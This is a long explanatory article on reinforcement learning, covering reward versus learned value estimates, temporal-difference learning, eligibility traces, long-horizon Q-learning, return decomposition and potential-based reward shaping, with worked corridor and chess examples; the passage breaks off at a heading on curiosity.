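# Evolved reward signals and learned value estimates in reinforcement learning agents

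## Reward, value, and where each comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome), and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. Nobody shows it the correct action, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that people have labelled. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, Marvin Minsky wrote his 1954 thesis about reinforcement learning, and Arthur Samuel of IBM used it to train a computer to play checkers. The approach had gone out of fashion by the late 1970s, when Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton took it up at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their work grew into the modern field and won them the 2024 Turing Award.

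Reward and estimated value both drive a reinforcement learning agent. The reward is the agent's score, and a programmer, natural selection, or an automated search usually determines what earns it, rather than the agent itself. The value estimate is the agent's forecast of future reward, which it learns mostly from experience. In everyday speech, both count as "finding something rewarding", so they are easy to confuse, and arguments about where an agent's goals come from often depend on which one the speaker means.

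### One game of chess

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. For a program that plays White, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. At each step the agent receives a state (the position on the board) and chooses an action (a legal move). Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

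In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move that does not end the game. An agent that wins on its fortieth move has received thirty-nine zeros and a single 1. A reward that is zero at almost every step is called sparse.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole future, and not just at the next step. That total is the return. Counted from step t, it is

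Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one later step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return of a chess game is simply its result. With γ = 0.99 a win that arrives on the fortieth move from now counts for 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, and a win on the tenth for about 0.91, so the agent would prefer to win quickly.

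The value of a position is the return to expect from it:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The value of a state s is the average return over all the ways the game might continue from s, given the agent's policy. With γ = 1, it equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Because value depends on the policy, the same endgame can be worth nearly 1 to a player who knows how to finish it and far less to a beginner. Practical chess agents don't have the exact values, so they keep an estimate, which researchers call a value function or a critic, and correct it as they play.

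If White blunders away a knight on move fifteen, the reward for that move is zero, just as it was for the good move before it. A competent player still knows at once that something has gone wrong, because their value estimate has dropped from perhaps +0.2 to −0.5. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave much the same example in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to learn that the move was bad, and that whatever led up to it was bad too.

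Without a value estimate, the learner has to wait for the final score and then apply it equally to every move. If White blunders but still wins, the blunder gets the same credit as the winning combination. Over enough games these errors average out, and Sutskever thinks that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, only more slowly. That seems right for chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself. But where the reward comes once a decade, a learner without a value function may never get enough rewards to learn from.

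### A fixed reward and a fallible estimate

Suppose White had given up the knight on purpose, for an attack that wins by force. An agent whose value estimate depends heavily on counting pieces will treat the sacrifice as a mistake and become less likely to play it again. The estimate is wrong, and only the results of games can correct it. Sutton, himself a chess player, has said he greatly admires how AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, gives up material for a positional advantage and stays behind for a long time. AlphaZero could learn this because its reward was the result of the game, with no extra reward for captures. A designer who rewards captures risks producing an agent that takes pieces but loses games.

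The difference between reward and learned value shows when the rules of a game change. In one variant of chess, the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins. Suppose an agent trained on ordinary chess is moved to this variant and is still rewarded only for winning. At first it protects its pieces, because its value estimates for them are still high, and it loses. The losses lower those estimates until the agent treats a spare knight as a burden. An agent whose reward included captures would keep valuing them however many games it played, because captures would be part of what it was learning to get.

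Psychologists make the same distinction in animals. A primary reward is one that evolution has built in, such as food. A secondary reinforcer, such as money, strengthens behaviour only because it has come to predict primary reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explain that a reinforcement learning agent's reward corresponds to primary reward, and that a learned value function in effect creates secondary reinforcers, because whatever predicts reward begins to act like a reward itself. Breaking this link shows which is which, because a secondary reinforcer that no longer leads to primary reward eventually loses its effect, as the knight did under the changed rules.

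Writers in the field often blur the distinction between a reward and a change in estimated value. In the Communications of the ACM account of chess, a rise in the predicted chance of winning "counts as an immediate reward", and Sutton talks in the same way. Strictly, the reward on that move is still zero, and it is the change in the estimate that strengthens the move. This matters in practice because an agent cannot accumulate these changes as it could rewards. With γ = 1, the changes over a whole game, including the final correction to the actual result, add up to the result minus the starting estimate, so a rise that is later reversed adds nothing to the total.

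### Who or what sets the reward

Sutton told Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that "the reward function is arbitrary." For a chess player, the reward is winning; for a squirrel, it may have to do with nuts; for animals in general, it is getting pleasure and avoiding pain. Learning works the same way whatever the reward is. Singh and colleagues consider this both a strength of reinforcement learning theory, because it makes the theory general, and a weakness, because it leaves open where rewards come from.

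In most engineering work a person writes the reward by hand, as with the +1 for a chess win, whereas animals' rewards evolved. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but an animal cannot observe its lifetime count of surviving offspring in time to learn from it. Evolution therefore attached reward to things that an animal can sense and that tended to accompany reproductive success, such as sweetness, warmth and the absence of pain. These proxies can become outdated, as in Sutskever's example of hunger, which he thinks guides people badly in a world with plenty of food.

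A reward signal can come from outside the learner but inside the body. Textbook diagrams show reward arriving from the environment, which Singh and colleagues consider seriously misleading for animals, because their reward signals always arise inside them, for instance in the brain's dopamine system. In their revised diagram, the organism contains both the learning agent and an internal environment that issues the rewards. When an animal finds food in the outside world, its internal environment produces the reward, and the learning agent does not choose what that reward is.

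Curiosity also fits this picture. Researchers call a reward intrinsic when the agent's own machinery computes it for something like novelty, rather than for doing the task. Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards as primary, present from the start of life. They cite a large body of psychological data against the alternative view that novelty is a secondary reinforcer, which animals seek because exploring has led to food in the past. They concede that the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is hard to draw precisely. Sutton also thinks an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better.

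Evolution might also have supplied part of the value estimate. Sutskever suggests something similar when he says that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution hard-coded. A built-in starting estimate and a built-in reward can look identical in a newborn, but experience can later overwrite the estimate, while it leaves the reward unchanged. It is not obvious whether an emotion such as fear is better described as a built-in estimate or a built-in reward.

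An automated search can also produce a reward function, by testing many candidates and keeping the one whose agents do best. Within a single lifetime, learning turns predictors of reward into secondary reinforcers. It is much less settled whether learning can ever produce a reward that no longer depends on what it once predicted.

### Two loops

Evolution and automated search share a structure, which Singh and colleagues set out formally. There is an outer loop, the outer search, and an inner one, lifetime learning. The outer search proposes a reward function. An agent with that reward and with fresh, nearly blank value estimates then enters an environment drawn from some range of environments, and it learns there until its life ends. A separate measure called fitness scores the whole life. After many such lives the outer search has an average fitness for that reward function, and it moves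 on to another candidate. The best reward function is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the full history of an agent learning with reward r, F is the fitness measure, and the average runs over environments. The agent never receives F. It learns from r alone, and r need not resemble F at all.

Evolution can build into the reward whatever holds in every environment, but an agent has to learn whatever is particular to its own environment and store it in its value estimates. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with simulated agents on a small grid that holds food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the time an agent spent not hungry, so drinking did not raise it directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward function their search found gave agents less reward when they were thirsty, as well as when they were hungry. Thirst prevented eating on every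 grid, so the reward could account for it, but the location of the water changed from grid to grid and each agent had to learn it.

An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle have learned that water is useful, because water predicts food and a good enough value estimate would reflect that. But in the lifetimes these agents had, the ones with a built-in penalty for thirst did better. A built-in reward can therefore help by saving the time learning would take, even when the agent could eventually have learned the same thing.

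In a conversation with Sutskever, Patel described the natural version of this picture, in which evolution is a search of some three billion years that results in a human lifetime. He offered it as one possible analogy for pre-training language models on text, and Sutskever accepted it only in part. It works better as a description of where human rewards come from, although no one runs natural selection and there is no fixed list of candidates.

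### A payoff ten years away

The conversation between Patel and Sutton included an example that tests these terms. A person who founds a company gets the reward, if there is one, about ten years later, when they sell it for perhaps a billion dollars. Patel observed that people work towards such distant rewards anyway, apparently by making up intermediate ones for themselves, and asked how an AI might do the same.

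Sutton replied that the field knows the answer very well, and that it is the same as in chess but on a larger scale: temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. A chess player's value function predicts the outcome of the game. Taking a piece raises that prediction, and the rise reinforces the move. Similarly, a founder who makes progress comes to think success is more likely, and that increase rewards the steps along the way.

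This is a convincing account of how progress can motivate, but it requires a discount factor very close to 1. At 0.99 per day, a billion dollars ten years away is worth about a ten-millionth of a dollar today, and the factor must be about 0.9998 for the money to keep even half its worth. The larger difficulty is explaining how the agent learns the value estimate. A chess program learns that knights matter by finishing many games, but a first-time founder regards a signed customer as good news without ever having sold a company.

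Sutton's wider picture of an agent offers a possible solution. In addition to a policy and a value function, the agent has a representation of its current situation and a model of what leads to what, which it learns from everything it observes, not only from reward. A founder can know from other people's companies that customers bring revenue and that revenue brings buyers. But applying this knowledge to a new company requires generalising well from one situation to another, and Sutton said in the same interview that the field has no methods that do this well. Patel disagreed, citing the range of mathematics problems that language models now solve. If Sutton is right, his answer describes how a founder's estimates function once they exist but leaves much of their origin unexplained.

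The founder's case raises three questions. How does an agent learn estimates good enough to guide its actions from a reward that almost never arrives? If good estimates can identify every useful step, what does a built-in reward provide that an estimate cannot? And can a new reward arise that no designer, evolutionary history or search program specified? The founder, for example, may have started for the money and come to care about the company. If the company were only a secondary reinforcer, its pull should fade once a sale became permanently impossible, but some founders would presumably carry on.

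## How an agent learns value estimates from a rare reward

A chess agent receives one meaningful reward per game but needs a value estimate for every position. It can wait until the game ends and compare each estimate with the result, or it can correct each estimate as soon as it has made the next one.

Waiting for the result is Monte Carlo learning. At the end of an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, the agent knows the return G that followed each state it visited. It then moves its estimate V(s) part of the way towards G:

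V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for G. Samuel's checkers program already used a version of it, and Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the method its first formal theory. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes the temporal-difference error

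δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the return from s. It should usually be a little better than V(s), because r is a reward the agent has observed, though γV(s′) is still an estimate. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning can correct an estimate sooner than Monte Carlo learning. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes but after 25 minutes is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. A TD learner can raise the 30-minute estimate at once, whereas a Monte Carlo learner has to get home first.

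Sutton also argued that TD estimates are often more accurate for the same amount of experience. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time, so its value is −0.8 if a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In one game the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. Monte Carlo learning moves the unfamiliar position's estimate towards +1. TD learning moves it towards −0.8, which is much closer to the position's true value, because the win came from later luck that had nothing to do with the unfamiliar position. Over many games the Monte Carlo estimate would also settle near −0.8, but each game pulls it towards +1 or −1.

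### A corridor with one reward

Suppose an agent always walks forward through a corridor of four states, S1 to S4, with a goal at the end. It gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. All the estimates start at 0, and the agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

On the first walk, the steps from S1 to S2, S2 to S3 and S3 to S4 all give δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no estimates change. The last step gives δ = 1, and V(S4) becomes 0.5. On the second walk, S4 already has a positive estimate when the agent moves there from S3, so δ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(S3) becomes 0.225.

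| After episode | V(S1) | V(S2) | V(S3) | V(S4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 0.365 | 0.626 | 0.844 | 0.992 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's influence moves back one state per episode. The estimate for S1 doesn't change until the fourth episode, and it takes seven episodes to reach half the state's true value. With this step size, the estimate for the first state in a corridor of k states reaches half the true value after 2k − 1 episodes, so a corridor of a thousand states would take 1,999.

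Monte Carlo learning would do better here, setting the four estimates to 0.365, 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single walk. Nothing in the corridor is random, so every walk produces the same return and learning from the final outcome adds no noise. TD learning has the advantage in tasks like the chess example, where chance events occur between an action and its result.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces combine the two methods. The agent keeps a number e(s) for each state, which records how recently it was there. At every step it multiplies all these numbers by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and then adds 1 to the number for the current state. When a TD error occurs, the agent updates every state in proportion to its trace:

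V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

With λ = 0.8 in the corridor, γλ is 0.72. When the agent first reaches the goal, the traces for S4, S3, S2 and S1 are 1, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.37, so a single walk updates all four estimates, to 0.5, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.19. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step method in the table, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo figures.

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a Monte Carlo target is right on average but has high variance, because it adds up every random event until the end of the episode. A one-step target includes only one random step, but it inherits any error in the next estimate. Raising λ reduces that inherited error but increases variance.

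Sutton measured this trade-off with a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk began in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it fell off one end, and the task was to predict the chance of finishing on the right. He made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners saw each set once, a λ of about 0.3 was the most accurate and λ = 1 was the least. When they went over the same ten walks repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing, one-step TD (λ = 0) was the most accurate. Repetition removed its one handicap, the slow backward spread of value estimates seen in the corridor. Monte Carlo learning (λ = 1) was still the least accurate, because it fitted the results of those ten walks, including their chance variation. One-step TD converged to the values implied by the transition frequencies in the data, which predict future walks better.

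Sutton also described a case in which TD learning fails. Suppose the bad position usually loses but always wins when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one. The TD learner would wrongly give the unfamiliar position a low value. This can happen only if the description of the bad position leaves out something that affects the result, which is common outside board games. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem with a hidden variable and finds that a large enough λ removes most of the performance loss, quite abruptly. Half of that loss was gone once the learner used real outcomes over about 1.9 to 3.4 times the hidden variable's correlation time, which is roughly how long the variable's past continues to influence it. No value of λ is safe everywhere, because the right one depends on how long the environment's hidden influences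 last.

### From estimates to actions

So far the agent has only made predictions while walking forward, but an actor-critic agent also uses its predictions to improve its behaviour. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate. After each action, the critic computes δ. Training then makes that action more likely in that state if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. According to Communications of the ACM, dopamine cells in the brain appear to carry a similar signal.

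Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step backwards and has the estimates from the end of episode 3. At S3, a step forward gives δ = 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45 = +0.34, and a step back gives δ = 0.9 × 0.101 − 0.45 = −0.36. Neither step earns any reward, but the critic's estimates already give the two steps opposite signs. Once the estimates are exact, the forward step gives δ = 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while the backward step still gives −0.17. A correct action therefore stops being reinforced when the critic fully predicts its consequences, whereas the agent would keep receiving a true reward.

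The most common actor-critic algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. The agent first collects a batch of experience with its current policy. It then gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. This is usually a weighted sum of TD errors in which λ appears again:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

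PPO next adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the policy therefore gains nothing by raising its probability more than 20% above the old one. The limit is there because the advantages describe the policy that collected the data, and they become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. Some methods for training language models keep the actor but drop the critic.

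TD-Gammon was one of two game-playing programs that made learned value estimates famous. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built it in the early 1990s. It was a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, using TD(λ), the method with eligibility traces. Its only reward came at the end of each game. After about 1.5 million games, it played close to the level of the best humans. Backgammon suited the method unusually well because dice rolls move the pieces toward home, so even random play eventually produces a winner and the program could easily reach a reward.

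AlphaZero, from 2017, also has a network that estimates values, which it uses to guide a search through possible continuations. But DeepMind trained those estimates on the final results of games, which is Monte Carlo learning in the terms used here, although the search adds a lot of lookahead. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, enough for the noise in the results to average out. Its success is therefore good evidence that learned value estimates are useful, but rather weak evidence that they require bootstrapping.

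### Three ways it goes wrong

None of these methods helps until the agent has found a reward. If all estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, every δ is zero too, and traces have no errors to pass back to earlier states. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a test environment called the combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start. If the only reward were at the end, an agent acting at random would open a four-state lock on one attempt in 16. For a lock with 512 states, the chance would be about one in 10¹⁵⁴. Something other than value learning has to get the agent to the reward, such as human demonstrations, a reward for novelty or extra rewards along the way (shaping).

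Value estimates can also grow without bound. Sutton proved that one-step TD estimates converge, on average, to the right values. His proof assumes a linear predictor, a small enough step size, state descriptions that the predictor can tell apart, and experience drawn from the process the predictor is learning to predict. Neural networks use the same weights for many states, so a correction to one estimate changes others.

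Learned value estimates can grow without limit even when there is no reward. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. With no reward, both values should be 0. If w = 1 and γ = 0.9, a step from the first state to the second gives δ = 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. With α = 0.5, w rises to 1.4. That also raises the second estimate to 2.8, so the next δ is larger and w rises to 1.96, and it keeps growing with each repetition. If the agent regularly continued past the second state, it would find no reward there and w would come back down. But this might never happen if the agent learns from someone else's records, in which the first step is common and the continuation rare.

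Researchers use the term "deadly triad" for the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation (shared weights, as in a neural network), and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another produced. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) observed its effect in a maze where a simulated humanoid robot received −1 or 0 at every step, so no true value could be above zero. In 14 of 15 training runs with one-step TD, the average estimate rose above zero and grew to more than 900.

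The last problem is that value estimates adjust slowly when the reward changes. If the agent has learned the corridor perfectly and the goal then stops giving a reward, only V(S4) falls on the next walk, to 0.5. V(S1) stays at 0.729 for three walks and is still at half that after seven, because the drop spreads back through the states exactly as slowly as the effect of the original reward did. The chess agent has the same problem when it has just switched to the variant where losing pieces wins. An agent with a model of the corridor could work out the new values without walking it again, but the estimates themselves don't record which reward they came from.

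### Errors that build up over long delays

An agent that has seen the reward many times, and whose estimates don't diverge, may still fail if the reward is delayed long enough. Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on value learning is about this problem, mostly in agents that learn Q-values (estimates of the return from taking a particular action in a state) at least partly from recorded data.

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount, on four simulated robot tasks. All four methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. For the method that scaled best, enlarging the network to 591 million parameters helped somewhat on some tasks, but the method still did not master them. The researchers had made the data broad enough to cover what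 the tasks required, so a failure to explore is unlikely to explain the results.

Their combination-lock experiment isolates the cause more clearly. They trained one version of a Q-learning network with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, which add up 64 real rewards before switching to an estimate. The two had similar TD errors, the usual measure of training, but the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the goal.

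Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show why a small TD error is so little comfort. Consider a fixed path with γ = 1 and a known final value. Let eₜ be the mismatch between the estimate at step t and the reward plus the estimate at step t + 1. True values have no such mismatches. It follows that the total error in the estimate at step t is

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

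where H is the number of steps in the path. Each estimate inherits every mismatch between itself and the end. If the mismatches are independent, with a typical size of 0.01, many cancel, and over 4,096 steps they add up to about 0.64. If they all point the same way, they add up to 41.

Xu and colleagues mainly analyse the case where mismatches partly cancel and the error grows with the square root of the path's length. By that rule, lengthening a combination lock from 512 states to 4,096 should make the error less than three times as large, if the mismatches stay the same size. In their own experiment, the measured error of one-step TD grew by three orders of magnitude. In a trained network, the mismatches evidently either grow with the length of the task or fail to cancel.

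Using more real rewards before each estimate shortens the chain, but with recorded data it also lets later mistakes distort the estimated value of earlier actions. If the person or program that made the recording blundered at step 10, the blunder lowers a 64-step target for the action at step 1, even though the agent being trained would have acted differently at step 10. In the humanoid maze, Abraham and colleagues found that agents trained with one-step TD never reached the goal, while those trained with four-step targets reached it 38.4% of the time and those trained with 64-step targets only 6.1%.

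One solution uses long recordings to set limits on the value estimates. The best possible behaviour from any point must do at least as well, on average, as copying some of the recorded actions and then behaving optimally. If an estimate is lower than the rewards in the recording plus the estimate at its end, training raises it. A matching rule lowers later estimates that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. With recordings of 64 steps, an agent trained this way reached the goal 75.7% of the time. The inequality holds only on average, so a lucky recording can push an estimate too high. However, in tests that added random noise to the actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step TD.

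Xu and colleagues instead continue along the recording at each step only if the critic rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. Otherwise, their method switches to the estimate. Across six groups of robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time, against 49% for the best ordinary TD method and 62% for the method of Abraham and colleagues. Surprisingly, 77% of its targets covered only one step, and none covered more than six. On the humanoid maze, however, it succeeded only 28% of the time, compared with the 75.7% that Abraham and colleagues had reported for their own method. The two groups used different recording lengths and training budgets, so it is hard to say which method is better for very long delays.

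Another approach is to treat a short sequence of actions as a single decision. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that with sequences of h actions, the factor by which errors accumulate falls from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). For γ = 0.99 and h = 10, it falls from 100 to about 10.5. However, the agent cannot react in the middle of a sequence. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a method of this kind did very well at moving two cubes but scored zero on both humanoid mazes. Combining it with their rule for when to trust the recording gave the highest average, 81%.

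These are large improvements, but the delays are still short by everyday standards. The longest tasks in these experiments last 5,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at the robot simulator's 50 steps per second. At the same rate, a founder learning from the sale of a company ten years later would have to pass value estimates back through about 16 billion steps.

### Moving the reward itself

Return decomposition avoids the long chain by changing when the reward arrives. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version and proved that the number of updates TD learning needs can grow exponentially with the delay. The corridor is a mild case by comparison, since each extra state added two episodes.

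RUDDER trains a separate network on finished episodes. The network reads each episode from the beginning and at every step predicts the final return. When the prediction changes, RUDDER gives the agent the change as reward at that step. If White's blunder on move fifteen lowers the predicted result from +0.2 to −0.5, the agent receives −0.7 on that move. At the end RUDDER adds a correction so the rewards of each episode still sum to the true result. Every policy therefore receives the same total as before, and the best policy for the new rewards is also the best for the old ones.

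If the predictions were perfect, the expected future reward after every step would be zero, because each action would already have received its full credit. The agent could then judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. These rewards are much like TD errors, but the network is trained by comparing its predictions directly with final results, so the error at one step doesn't feed into the training target for the step before. The network is an LSTM, which has a memory, so it can store an important event when it happens and keep its prediction unchanged until another important event occurs.

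On small tasks designed to have long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than TD or Monte Carlo methods, and its lead grew with the delay. The results were less striking on 52 Atari video games, where PPO with RUDDER finished with a higher score than PPO alone on 29 games and a lower one on 23. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to RUDDER would occur about a quarter of the time. The gains were clearest on four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers acknowledge that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards. RUDDER also needs finished episodes with different results to learn from, so it cannot help an agent that has never found a reward.

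Later methods divide up the return more simply. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return, and another gives every step an equal share. The errors in equal shares average out over enough episodes, as they do whenever an agent learns from the final score alone.

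In RUDDER, the agent receives rewards for intermediate steps that no designer specified, and a learned network sets their size. The rewards in each episode must add up to the original reward, so they can change how quickly the agent learns but not which behavior is best.

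## What theory says about changing the reward

RUDDER only moves existing reward around, but designers more often add new reward to guide the agent towards something it would otherwise take too long to find. This shaping can change which behaviour is best as well as how fast the agent learns.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent received a reward for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on part of every lap.

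### A bonus in the corridor

The four-state corridor gives a numerical example of the same failure. Suppose the agent can now step backwards as well as forwards, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal as before. To encourage progress, the designer gives the agent a bonus of 0.3 every time it enters S3.

From S2, an agent that walks to the goal collects 0.3 on the first step and 1 on the third, for a discounted return of 0.3 + 0.81 = 1.11. An agent that shuttles between S2 and S3 forever collects 0.3 on every second step, for a return of 0.3/(1 − 0.81) = 1.58. Shuttling is therefore the best policy. Even at S4, one step from the goal, the agent gets a higher return by turning back.

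In this corridor, where γ = 0.9, a bonus below 1 − γ² = 0.19 would have been harmless. With γ = 0.99 the limit falls to about 0.02, so a designer who guesses the bonus can easily set it too high.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way of adding reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the original reward,

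F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ(S3) = 0.3 and let every other potential be 0. Entering S3 now adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.3. The subtraction comes one step later, so from S2 it counts for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the two changes cancel exactly on each shuttle.

| Starting state | Goal, with bonus | Shuttle, with bonus | Goal, with potential | Shuttle, with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
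| S2 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0 |
| S3 | 0.90 | 1.42 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| S4 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0 |

### Why potentials are safe

The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the extra rewards, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, and a sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. After T steps all that remains is

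γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at step T, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Either way the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), and so

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence which state it starts in. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the others keep their order. As Klassen points out, this also means that a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the original one.

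The potential can be any function. If a designer gave a dead end a high potential, the agent would waste time there at first, but the dead end would not become part of the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change may produce a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Some of these changes are harmless in particular environments, such as a bonus below 0.19 in the corridor, but to use such a bonus safely, the designer must know more about the corridor than the theorem requires.

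The ideal potential is the true value function. With it, the agent's reward at each step equals the temporal-difference error of a perfect critic. In the corridor, this reward is zero for a forward step and negative for a backward one. The agent doesn't need to look ahead, because it can distinguish a good step from a bad one by the next reward alone. A designer who knew the true values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough guess at them can also help. Klassen describes a grid that Ng and colleagues tested, where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. One of their potentials rose with every flag.

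Rewards for intermediate goals can thus be consistent with the final goal. The founder could earn a reward for signing a customer if losing that customer took the reward away. The theorem rules out a reward that the founder could collect repeatedly by losing customers and signing them again.

### The same thing as a head start

Adding potential-based shaping rewards is equivalent to changing an agent's initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Given the same experiences, the two agents make identical updates.

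Take two agents in the corridor with α = 0.5. Ada gets the shaping reward from Φ(S3) = 0.3, and all her estimates start at 0. Ben gets no shaping, but his estimate for S3 starts at 0.3. When they step from S2 to S3, their errors are

Ada: δ = 0.27 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.27

Ben: δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27

When they continue to S4, Ada's error is −0.3 because she is penalized for leaving S3, and Ben's is −0.3 because S3 led to no reward. Ada's estimate for S3 is now −0.15 and Ben's is 0.15. The gap is still 0.3 and stays there for the rest of their lives, because each update begins from the same gap and changes both estimates by the same amount.

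Wiewiora proved the result for Q-values, where a state's potential raises the estimates for all its actions by the same amount. Nearly all reinforcement learning agents choose by comparing the actions available in one state, so this equal increase doesn't change which one they choose. The result also holds for other temporal-difference methods and for eligibility traces.

A built-in reward of this kind is therefore equivalent to an initial value estimate. Ada receives her extra reward until she dies, yet she behaves exactly like someone who was born with an estimate of S3's value and then corrected it through experience. If evolution had given animals a potential-based reward for being near water, an observer watching them learn could not distinguish it from an inborn expectation that water is good. A built-in reward whose effect experience cannot overwrite has to take some other form.

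The proof assumes that the agent stores its value estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In that case, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. It is harder to initialize a neural network to chosen estimates, so a shaping reward may be the easier way to supply the same knowledge.

Keeping the best policy intact also doesn't make an agent learn quickly. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, estimates that are too high cut this to polynomial time, because the estimate for a state falls after the agent visits it, and the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping made learning only marginally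 faster than ordinary shaping. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

### Curiosity and the television

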